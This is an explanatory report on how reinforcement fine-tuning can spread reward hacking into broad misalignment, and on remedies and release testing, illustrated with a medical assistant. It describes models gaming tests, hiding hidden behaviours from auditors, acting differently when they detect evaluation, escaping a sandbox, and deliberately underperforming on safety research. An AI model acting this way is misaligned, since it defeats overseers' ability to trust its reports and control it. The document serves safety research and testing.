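A team can revert to an earlier copy of the model only if it notices the cheating. Cheating that monitors and reviewers miss stays in the released model and can do harm in two ways. The model may keep cheating at its task, for example by agreeing with mistaken patients. It may also start to deceive or harm people in situations unrelated to the task, which is called broad misalignment. Most methods in this section aim to prevent broad misalignment, and a method that succeeds may still do nothing about cheating on the task.

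### How a narrow reward can spread

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bad reward in one subject affects a model's conduct elsewhere. They trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with graders designed to reward wrong answers. Each run covered one subject: health advice, legal advice, car maintenance or computer code. In the code runs, the grader rewarded insecure programs. Other runs used a grader that rewarded accurate answers.

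The team then asked the models 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models rewarded for wrong answers gave more of these harmful answers as training went on, and substantially more in many of the subjects.

This is surprising because the reward is only a number. Earlier experiments trained models to reproduce written bad answers, whose wording might itself have conveyed malice. A grader's high scores for bad car advice convey much less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on something the model already contains.

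The researchers ran the same experiments on a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, which had no safety training, and it became much more misaligned than the safety-trained version. In similar experiments with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o, safety training made no real difference. The researchers attribute this contrast to reinforcement learning working on the model's own answers, which makes its initial behaviour matter more. If they are right, a team that starts RFT from a model without safety training takes a larger risk, even if it plans to add safety training later.

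To find out what had changed inside the models, the team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature, which normally responds to toxic speech by unsavoury characters, was more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. During its initial training, a model probably learns to imitate many kinds of character. Rewarding bad advice may then strengthen a character who gives it, along with that character's other habits. The reasoning of some o3-mini models included mentions of such characters, such as a "bad boy persona".

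A grader that deliberately rewards wrong answers is cruder than most real grading mistakes. When the same researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero on the 44 questions but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A team that used only those questions would have missed these changes.

The share of bad examples also matters. In supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when three-quarters of the examples were bad. The toxic feature was already more active with 5 percent bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. It might therefore serve as an early warning, but the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning and from a kind of misalignment the researchers already knew how to look for.

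### Cheating compared with a patched environment

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding environments became broadly misaligned. Outsiders couldn't check this directly because the models and environments weren't public. Jose and Stastny (2026) built an open version of the setup in *Shallow Beliefs*.

Jose and Stastny took 103 coding problems and made the tests incorrect, so that a correct program would fail. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on these problems with GRPO for 24 steps. The prompt described two ways to cheat. A program could exit before the tests ran, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly every rollout.

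The misalignment score was the average of ten measures. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model through 101 scenarios. In the ninth, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the tenth, the model worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for a legal violation to gain more influence.

In the ordinary runs, misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. It didn't rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat, and models trained in a patched version of the environment also scored lower on misalignment than those that cheated. Any further training can change a model's behavior, so without these comparisons, 24 steps of coding practice might explain the increase.

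The patched runs are a good control only if the model could still earn rewards in them. If the tests had still been wrong after the loopholes were closed, nearly every rollout would have failed and GRPO would have had little to reinforce. A team making its own comparison should check that the model learns the task in the patched run.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and compared them with models trained in the same way but with the loopholes disabled. The main prompts described the cheats and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most settings, but misalignment spread unevenly. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo framed its colleague in 27 percent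 of attempts in one of the most misaligned of these runs, while GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed.

Results from the small Olmo model also show why the control is necessary. In one set of runs, the version trained without loopholes drifted slightly toward misalignment too, which made it harder to tell how much of the cheating version's change came from cheating.

Another result suggests that these models are less susceptible. When Golechha and colleagues trained the larger Olmo on insecure code, the standard way to produce broad misalignment, its average score rose by only about 4 percentage points. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also provides evidence that a model can learn to cheat without becoming severely misaligned more broadly.

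Cheating can therefore lead to broad misalignment but does not always do so, and nobody can yet predict which models are at risk. Where possible, patching the environment is the best remedy because it prevents both the cheating and any broader misalignment that would follow, but a team can only patch loopholes it knows about.

### How inoculation prompting works

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. This changes what the cheating means to the model but isn't intended to stop it.

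Suppose the prompt asks for a working program and the model rigs the tests instead. Because the model has ignored what the developers wanted, reinforcing that rollout may also reinforce a general disregard for other people's wishes. If the prompt instead says that the developers are looking for weaknesses in the tests and would like the model to exploit them, the model is following instructions when it rigs the tests, so reinforcing the same program is less likely to make the model deceptive elsewhere. The team removes the permission after training.

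Jose and Stastny tried two such prompts, both adapted from Anthropic's study. In one, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script and that this was an unusual request. In the other, they asked it to cheat whenever it could, explained that this would help the developers understand their environments, and described cheating as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

The inoculated models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to. This result comes from five runs of one model in one environment. Jose and Stastny report significance tests only for other pairs of conditions, so chance may account for part of the gap in misalignment scores between models that cheated with inoculation and those that cheated without it.

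### Why the replications disagree

The UK institute's results were quite different. Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo six times, varying the text added to the end of the prompt. Some additions invited cheating, some discouraged it, one was neutral, and one run had no added text. The model learned to cheat in all six runs. Misalignment on the blackmail and framing tests was highest with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. Jose and Stastny summarise these results as showing no measurable benefit.

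It's weak evidence against the method, because each prompt had only one run and the differences weren't clear. The runs also used a KL penalty of 0.02, and the institute's later experiments suggested that misalignment spreads more without one. If cheating caused little misalignment in this setting, inoculation would have had little to prevent. The Olmo model had a tenth as many parameters as Llama, and may have been worse at connecting a permission in the prompt with its own behaviour. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

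In their December 2025 benchmark, Wong and colleagues found that inoculation only partly reduced the cheating itself and that the effect varied between runs.

| Experiment | Outcome of interest | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny, Llama-3.3-70B | Spread to other behaviour | Close to models that never cheated |
| Golechha and colleagues, Olmo-7B | Spread to other behaviour | No clear benefit; one run per prompt |
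| Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Cheating on the task | Incomplete and variable reduction |

These results are more compatible than they seem. A model can keep cheating at coding but behave well elsewhere, or it can stop cheating when the prompt no longer permits it but still have picked up other bad habits. Both outcomes matter for a medical assistant. Suppose inoculation keeps the model from lying about its own conduct, but the model still tells patients that their chest pain is heartburn because they suggested it. Patients are then in danger even though the misalignment hasn't spread.

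A team therefore has to measure both with the inoculation prompt removed. It should also test prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, because the model may have learned to cheat when someone says that cheating is allowed, and a user might say so by accident. For example, a patient who writes "just tell me what I want to hear" comes fairly close to giving that permission.

### Choosing the prompt

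The prompt has to describe the behaviour well enough for the model to connect the behaviour to the prompt. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which complex traits required specific prompts. "You may exploit the tests" clearly covers a program that exits early, but it is less clear that "you may exploit the grader" covers a doctor's tone that is slightly too reassuring, because the model may not treat reassurance as an exploit.

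This is a serious limitation for undetected cheating, because the team can't describe it precisely. A general permission covers more kinds of cheating but may not be specific enough to work. The team could base the prompt on exploits found in trial runs, then check whether the prompt also limits the spread from an exploit it doesn't mention.

Inoculation can also make cheating start sooner. In Golechha and colleagues' six runs, the model learned to cheat fastest with the prompts that asked it to cheat. This is a problem even if misalignment doesn't spread, because the model learns nothing more from a task once every rollout cheats. A model that starts to cheat at step 10 instead of step 80 loses 70 steps in which it might have learned to solve the problems honestly.

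Putting an inoculation prompt before every task makes little sense. A team might use one only in environments where it suspects a loophole it can't close, and compare honest performance with a run that lacks the prompt. Some behaviour is too dangerous to permit even in training. If the exploit is to recommend a high drug dose because the grader rewards decisive answers, the developers should fix the grader or remove the task.

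The same prompt must be present when the model generates its answers and when it is trained on them. In an experiment by Azarbal and colleagues that used different prompts for the two steps, even training on honest answers made the model cheat more. A team could get the same result if it deletes the inoculation text from its saved rollouts before training on them.

It is also unclear how well inoculation combines with a monitor's penalty. The prompt would permit cheating while the reward penalised it, and the model might no longer treat a cheat that evades the penalty as permitted.

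### Training on documents beforehand

Inoculation prompting only works if the developers control the prompts used in training, and a company that releases a model for others to fine-tune doesn't control them. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether they could give a model the same message in advance by training it on documents that presented cheating as acceptable.

Jose and Stastny used other AI models to write about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million tokens, set in a world where people saw reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training environments. One was an invented magazine article from 2035 about OpenAI's boat-racing agent, describing how people first saw its behaviour as a warning and later as a model for safety research. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary ones, trained Llama on the mixture, and then put it through the same coding environment.

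The documents changed the model's opinions as intended on every test. The model described reward hacking more favourably, approved of its own cheating answers, and mostly kept this view when another model argued against it. It also applied the idea to related tasks that didn't mention cheating directly.

After learning to cheat, however, the document-trained models were more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Their four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five ordinary cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. By chance alone, all four would score above all five less than 1 percent of the time. The document-trained models scored worse on all ten measures.

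Part of the difference existed before the coding began, because the documents alone raised the model's score on the blackmail test from almost zero to about 0.9. That adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten measures. Jose and Stastny don't know why the documents had this effect, and critics have called the test's scenario unrealistic. The next table leaves that test out.

| Model and training | Score before | Score after | Change |
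|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama, learned to cheat | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Document-trained Llama, learned to cheat | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |
| Document-trained Llama, patched environment | 0.298 | 0.334 | +0.036 |

Cheating raised the document-trained model's score four times as much as the ordinary model's. The patched environment accounts for only about a quarter of that increase, so most of it seems to come from the cheating. The table also shows that the spread was small in ordinary Llama without the blackmail test. Its score rose about as much as the document-trained model's did in the patched environment.

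Faster cheating probably doesn't explain the result. The document-trained models started cheating sooner, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, but both kinds of model ended up cheating almost all the time, and misalignment stopped rising once cheating had become the norm. The share of synthetic documents wasn't too high either. When Jose and Stastny reduced it from 50 percent to 10 and then 1 percent, the model's misalignment before coding rose slightly.

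They think the documents failed because the model's original training contains a great deal of text that connects cheating with bad character, and the documents had to override that connection. The documents praised cheating, but they may also have strengthened the connection by making cheating a more prominent idea.

A second experiment supports part of this explanation. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI models which cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. Llama didn't strongly associate the two beforehand, and learning to cheat didn't normally change its ethical reasoning. When it was trained on the documents and then learned to cheat, it gave many more answers based on consequences. Training on documents could therefore create a new association that affected later learning, although it couldn't remove an existing one.

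These results may not hold for a much larger or better-written set of documents. The experiment used one model and updated only a small set of added parameters. Documents about the exact cheats in the environment might have worked better than general praise of reward hacking. Even so, a team shouldn't rely on a model's stated opinions to predict how later training will change it. A model that gives sensible answers about the purpose of a medical grader may still generalise badly once it learns to exploit the grader.

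### Safety training after reinforcement fine-tuning

The fourth safeguard on Taveekitworachai and colleagues' list, post-training alignment, is a way to repair the model after training. The team training the model can use supervised fine-tuning on written examples of safe and honest behaviour, or reinforcement learning with a grader that scores safety.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for such a repair. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on good examples, four at a time. Within 35 steps, or 140 examples, this reversed nearly all the measured misalignment. Only 0.1 percent of the model's answers counted as misaligned after training on secure programs, and 0.5 percent after training on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault.

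The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from another subject seem to suppress the misbehaviour that spread to other areas, but they leave more of the insecure coding in place than examples of secure code do.

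General honesty training may therefore not be enough to repair a medical assistant that has learned to flatter patients. The training data should also include examples in which a patient suggests a wrong diagnosis and the assistant politely corrects it. In some examples the patient should be right, or the model may learn to contradict everyone.

An important limitation of this experiment is that supervised fine-tuning, not RFT, had caused the misalignment, and the researchers already knew what was wrong. They warn that light fine-tuning may not repair other kinds of misalignment. A habit reinforced over thousands of rewarded rollouts could be harder to remove.

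Anthropic's study comes closer to a real case. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes the study as finding that three measures worked: preventing the cheating, inoculation prompting, and safety training on diverse situations. The diversity probably matters because safety training on ordinary conversations alone may not change what a model does when it has files, tools and a goal.

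### Which kind of safety training works better

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared supervised and reinforcement learning as ways to make reasoning models safer. The supervised training used several public datasets that pair harmful requests with safe reasoning and answers. In the reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to the requests from one dataset, STAR-1, and a learned reward model scored the answers.

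The table gives safety scores from 0 to 1 on two benchmarks of harmful requests. AttaQ uses a reward model to rate how harmless the answers are, and AIR-Bench measures how often the tested model refuses.

| Safety training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
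| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement, STAR-1 requests | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of method. Training on SafeChain, a collection intended to improve safety, made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe. STAR-1 helped both models in the table, but it did little for Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture. When Jia and colleagues trained that model on STAR-1, its AttaQ score rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. They suspect the difference arose because another DeepSeek model wrote the STAR-1 answers, in a style that suits related models. A team can't assume that a collection that made one model safer will do the same for another.

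Reinforcement learning did slightly better than supervised training and mostly preserved the models' reasoning. The DeepSeek model's score on hard science questions fell from 49.2 to 47.5 percent with supervised STAR-1 training but rose slightly to 49.7 percent with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's score, however, fell from 59.5 to 58.3 percent with reinforcement learning and stayed about the same with supervised training.

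AIR-Bench rewards refusals, so a model that refused every request would get full marks. A medical assistant that did this would be useless, and possibly dangerous in an emergency. The repair should include both harmful requests and ordinary questions about overdoses, poisons and injuries, and the team should measure how often the model refuses each kind. Neither benchmark tests whether safety training removes reward hacking.

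### Whether the repair reaches unfamiliar tasks

Safety training is most useful if it improves behaviour in situations the developers didn't think to include, and there is some evidence that it can. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, and openness about uncertainty. It reported broad improvements on several alignment benchmarks.

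Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with open-weight models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps of 512 rollouts each. The model improved in subjects left out of training and on separate alignment tests, and was harder to push into a harmful role. But two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their training situations weren't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

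In other attempts, the effects have faded sooner. Jose and Stastny describe an OpenAI experiment that trained a model on documents about well-behaved AI. The effects were strong in tests that resembled the documents, but often disappeared in more realistic settings or after further training. The order of training therefore matters. If a team repairs a model and then runs more RFT to recover lost accuracy, it has to check the repair again and may have to repeat it.

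A reasonable design would divide the safety examples by type before training. For a medical assistant, the team might train against flattery, invented citations and overconfident diagnoses, and keep other situations for testing, such as pressure from a hospital manager to hide an error. If behaviour improves only on the types used in training, the safety training has fixed the known faults but probably not the underlying tendency. The team should also run the same safety training on a copy of the starting model that never went through RFT. If the two models still differ afterwards, some of the drift remains.

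### When varied training favours seeking reward

The natural response to a narrow repair is to train on more varied situations. With reinforcement learning, however, a model could learn to behave well in all of them only because it has become good at working out what each grader rewards.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

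As an invented example, suppose training has 400 steps, and each step that rewards a strategy multiplies that strategy's weight by 1.02. In every environment, the model can succeed either with a trick that works only there or with the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. At the start, each trick has 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy.

| | One environment | 40 environments |
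|---|---|---|
| Steps that reward each trick | 400 | 10 |
| Steps that reward the general strategy | 400 | 400 |
| Final weight of the general strategy, relative to a trick | 0.001 | 2.3 |

With one environment, both strategies grow at the same rate and the trick stays far ahead. With 40 environments, the general strategy gains from every step while each trick gains from only 10 steps, so the general strategy overtakes them all. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. When reward-seeking was rarer at the start, training needed more variety before it took over, but enough variety could make up for a very low starting probability.

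Honest problem-solving also works in many environments, so varied training should reinforce it too. The danger is greatest where honest work scores poorly, because there only reward-seeking still earns a high score. Varied training would presumably be much safer with accurate graders than with a loophole in every tenth grader.

There is some evidence that real models change in this way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. The method relies on document training only to teach new facts about a grader, and Jose and Stastny found document training effective for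 that kind of task.

The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in size and training, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

A reward-seeking medical model would stop flattering patients as soon as a safety grader penalised flattery, and it would score the same as a model that had become more honest. It might start again after release if it then treated patients' approval as the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on written examples avoids some of this risk because it involves no grader, so it seems sensible to use it for part of the repair. The team should also include situations where the answer favoured by the apparent grader would not serve the patient, and reward the answer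 that does.

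## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

A release test has to establish whether the fine-tuned model is safe enough for its intended use and whether training made it worse than the starting model. Comparing the two models can reveal new behavior that breaks no safety limit now but will cause problems later. The comparison isn't enough by itself, because a model that is safer than a dangerous starting model may still be too dangerous to release.

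### Setting up the test

The team should write the test before training starts, because people who have spent weeks on a model tend to find reasons why a failure doesn't count.

1. List the hazards and set a failure limit for each. Clinicians or safety engineers should set the limits, since the people training the model have an interest in loose ones.
2. Collect test cases that nobody has used for training, for adjusting the reward or for choosing a monitor.
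3. Run the cases on the starting model twice, to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Run the same cases on the fine-tuned model, using the instructions, tools and settings that the released product will have.
5. Compare the two models case by case, and have a specialist read every new serious failure.

For a medical assistant, the list might begin like this (the limits are invented):

| Part of the test | Example of a failure | Limit |
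|---|---|---|
| Task hazards | Recommends a fatal dose | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| Task hazards | Agrees with a mistaken patient | At most 5 percent of cases, and no more often than the starting model |
| General safety | Helps with a harmful request, or refuses an ordinary question about overdoses | At most 1 percentage point above the starting model |
| Unfamiliar situations | Hides an error because a hospital manager asks it to | None in 300 varied scenarios |
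| Cheating | Copies a diagnosis from a leaked file | None |

The team should also test several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). The last one isn't always the best, and the team can't tell from the reward curve which one is. A hazard that becomes steadily more common across checkpoints is a warning, even if its rate at the last checkpoint is still within the limit.

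### Comparing the models case by case

Suppose a team runs 2,000 medical cases on both models:

| | Fine-tuned model safe | Fine-tuned model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model safe | 1,925 | 30 |
| Starting model unsafe | 10 | 35 |

The starting model failed in 45 cases and the fine-tuned model in 65. Based on the totals alone, we would expect a rise this large by chance about 3 percent of the time. Comparing the models case by case gives stronger evidence that training had an effect. Only the 40 cases where their results differ are relevant, and the fine-tuned model alone failed in 30 of these, while the starting model alone failed in 10. If training had no effect, these two outcomes should be about equally common, and a split of 30 to 10 or worse would occur only about 0.1 percent of the time.

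The 30 new failures also show where the model has drifted. For example, nearly all of them might involve patients who suggested a harmless diagnosis. That pattern would be a reason not to release the model even if fine-tuning had also fixed 30 earlier failures, leaving the total unchanged.

Results for different hazards need to be kept separate. Cho and colleagues compared six fine-tuned models with their starting models. The average share of harmful answers fell, but on the 100 requests about physical danger, the share rose in four of the six models, from 45 to 55 percent in one and from 27 to 34 percent in another. These rises may be due to chance because there were so few requests, but this benchmark matters more for a robot than the one on hate speech.

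Cho and colleagues tested for evidence that harm had increased. A small test will rarely find such evidence, even if harm has increased, so the team should base its release decision on evidence that any increase is below a margin chosen beforehand. In the 2,000 cases above, failures rose by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.6 points. The model would fail a test with a margin of 1 point, because the true increase could well be larger.

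### How many clean trials are enough

For rare disasters, both models may get through the whole test without a failure. What matters then is how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This equals 5 percent when pn is about 3. A clean test of n trials therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, and supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Any failure raises the number:

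| Failures found | 95% upper limit | Trials needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The team has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result passes, the limit no longer holds.

Grading 30,000 answers takes more work than generating them. If an automated judge misses half of the fatal errors, 30,000 trials with no detected errors provide only as much evidence as 15,000 accurately graded trials, so the team needs 60,000 to compensate. The trials also have to be independent. Asking 300 questions 100 times each produces 30,000 answers, but if a failure depends mainly on the question, the test supports only the claim that fewer than 1 percent of questions cause it.

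A team can run fewer trials by concentrating on the conversations where a hazard can occur. Suppose 1 percent of patients mention chest pain, and the hazard is telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home. After 300 chest-pain trials without a failure, the upper limit on the hazard's rate is 1 percent of those cases, or 1 in 10,000 of all conversations. This assumes the hazard arises only in chest-pain cases, but some heart attacks cause jaw pain or nausea instead, so the team would need to test those too.

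Choosing a checkpoint by its test results weakens those results as evidence of safety. If five checkpoints each have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and each goes through 1,000 separate trials, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 90 percent. The team should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new cases.

### When tests are unlike real use

The 3/n rule applies only to the kinds of cases included in the test. Suppose the test consists of well-written questions, while 1 percent of real patients are frightened and write in fragments. If the model gives fatal advice to 5 percent of these patients, the overall rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. A test without such messages could show no failures in 30,000 trials, and another 30,000 of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

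The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these results, which come from one task, very tentative. But if a medical model were also five times as likely to fail outside a test, 30,000 test trials without a failure would support an upper limit of only 1 in 2,000 on its failure rate in use.

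The best remedy is to make the test resemble real use as closely as possible. A team can test the model on past patient conversations, with identities removed but spelling mistakes and missing details left in. The team can also run the model in the background of an existing service, where it answers real questions but only clinicians see the answers. A driving model can plan routes while a person drives, though this trial can't show how the model would recover from its own mistakes.

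### Testing for cheating

Reviewers and automated judges can both miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program can detect their use. A medical team could similarly leave a file of plausible but wrong diagnoses where the model can find it. If the model repeats one of them, it has probably copied it from the file.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests models on tasks with shortcuts that might arise naturally, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from information around the task. It also chains tasks together to imitate longer work. Among 13 leading models, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. A fine-tuned model needs its own test because its training may have rewarded shortcuts that the original model never used.

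Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

Tests of agents also need secure containment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped an offline sandbox during a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

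### Automated auditors

A fixed test covers the hazards the team has thought of, and automated auditors search for others. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, starts with short descriptions of situations to explore, called seeds. An auditor model turns each seed into a long conversation with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript for worrying or strange behaviour. People can then read the highest-scoring transcripts.

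In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often auditing tools find a problem known to exist. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

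| Investigator's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and saved Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

In the most successful setup, a helper model wrote many fragments of plain text, and the model under test continued them outside the usual chat format.

Petri's transcripts made some behaviours easier to find and others harder. They raised the number of runs that found the habit of agreeing with users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but for a behaviour related to animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37. The standard seeds mostly concerned dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and investigators who read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often. Some also misread good evidence. One model's transcripts described it becoming more enthusiastic as conversations went on, which the investigators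 mistook for flattery.

The investigators did worst on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing, succeeding in 22 percent of runs on average. On these models, no extra tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Accidental drift may be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide it, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour that emerges more diffusely could be harder to find than behaviour planted by a narrow round of fine-tuning.

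Unlike these investigators, a fine-tuning team can run the same audit on the starting model and compare the results. It should write its own seeds from the list of hazards and use more than one tool. An audit that finds no problems is still weak evidence of safety when the tool misses most of the problems planted to test it.

Better auditors are possible. Rosu and Wang trained one with pairwise rewards, and it learned to run controlled experiments, varying one scenario in several ways instead of pressing the model to confess. Its weak point seems to be realism. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to only 14.0, far below its other scores, although Claude Opus 4.6 did no better on realism.

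Anthropic points out that after finding a worrying transcript, the team still has to judge whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way there. A low rate of bad behaviour may only mean that the auditors didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to provoke it.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

Good tests don't help if the people in charge of the release discount the results. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and described how the decision went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

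The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery to check their concern, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

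A medical assistant rewarded for patients' approval could go wrong in the same way, and a trial that measured patient satisfaction would make it look better. OpenAI has since said it will block releases based on such impressions even when the numbers look good.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

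The 2026 testers had a standard that the model didn't meet, which is much easier to defend against a launch date than the 2025 testers' feeling that something was wrong. The decision doesn't show that the standard was strict enough, or that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is free of the same fault. A smaller team can learn from both cases by deciding in advance who may block a release, and by testing further when a clinician feels uneasy but can't explain why.

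### Whether newer models cheat less

In December 2026 several outlets reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals' agents. Their figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker's reward-hacking test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent.

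On the same test, newer models cheated less often than older ones from the same company. Faisal reports cheating rates of 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1 percent for the newer Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, and its Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The error ranges are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), but chance can't explain the largest differences.

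The improvement may be smaller outside the test. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 percent of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10 percent, whereas Gray Swan found 4.1 percent for both. In some of Fable 5.2's apparently honest answers, peralice found on closer inspection that the model had misreported the numbers used in its code.

Højmark and colleagues found in July 2026 that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. This suggests that a model could get a low score without becoming more honest, by avoiding cheating only where a grader seems likely to object. Their experiment used an older model without safety training, so it doesn't show that this explains Gray Swan's results. A team can test for this behavior by presenting the same case twice, once with signs that an examiner will read the answer and once as an ordinary patient's message.

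A model can also do poor work without cheating. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when asked to do safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the prompt described the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when the prompt described it as improving AI capabilities. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

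Finding this required comparing pairs of tasks that differed only in their framing. A count of cheating or an average score on either kind of task would not have revealed it. A medical team could use the same design to check whether the assistant works less carefully for patients who smoke or ask about abortion.

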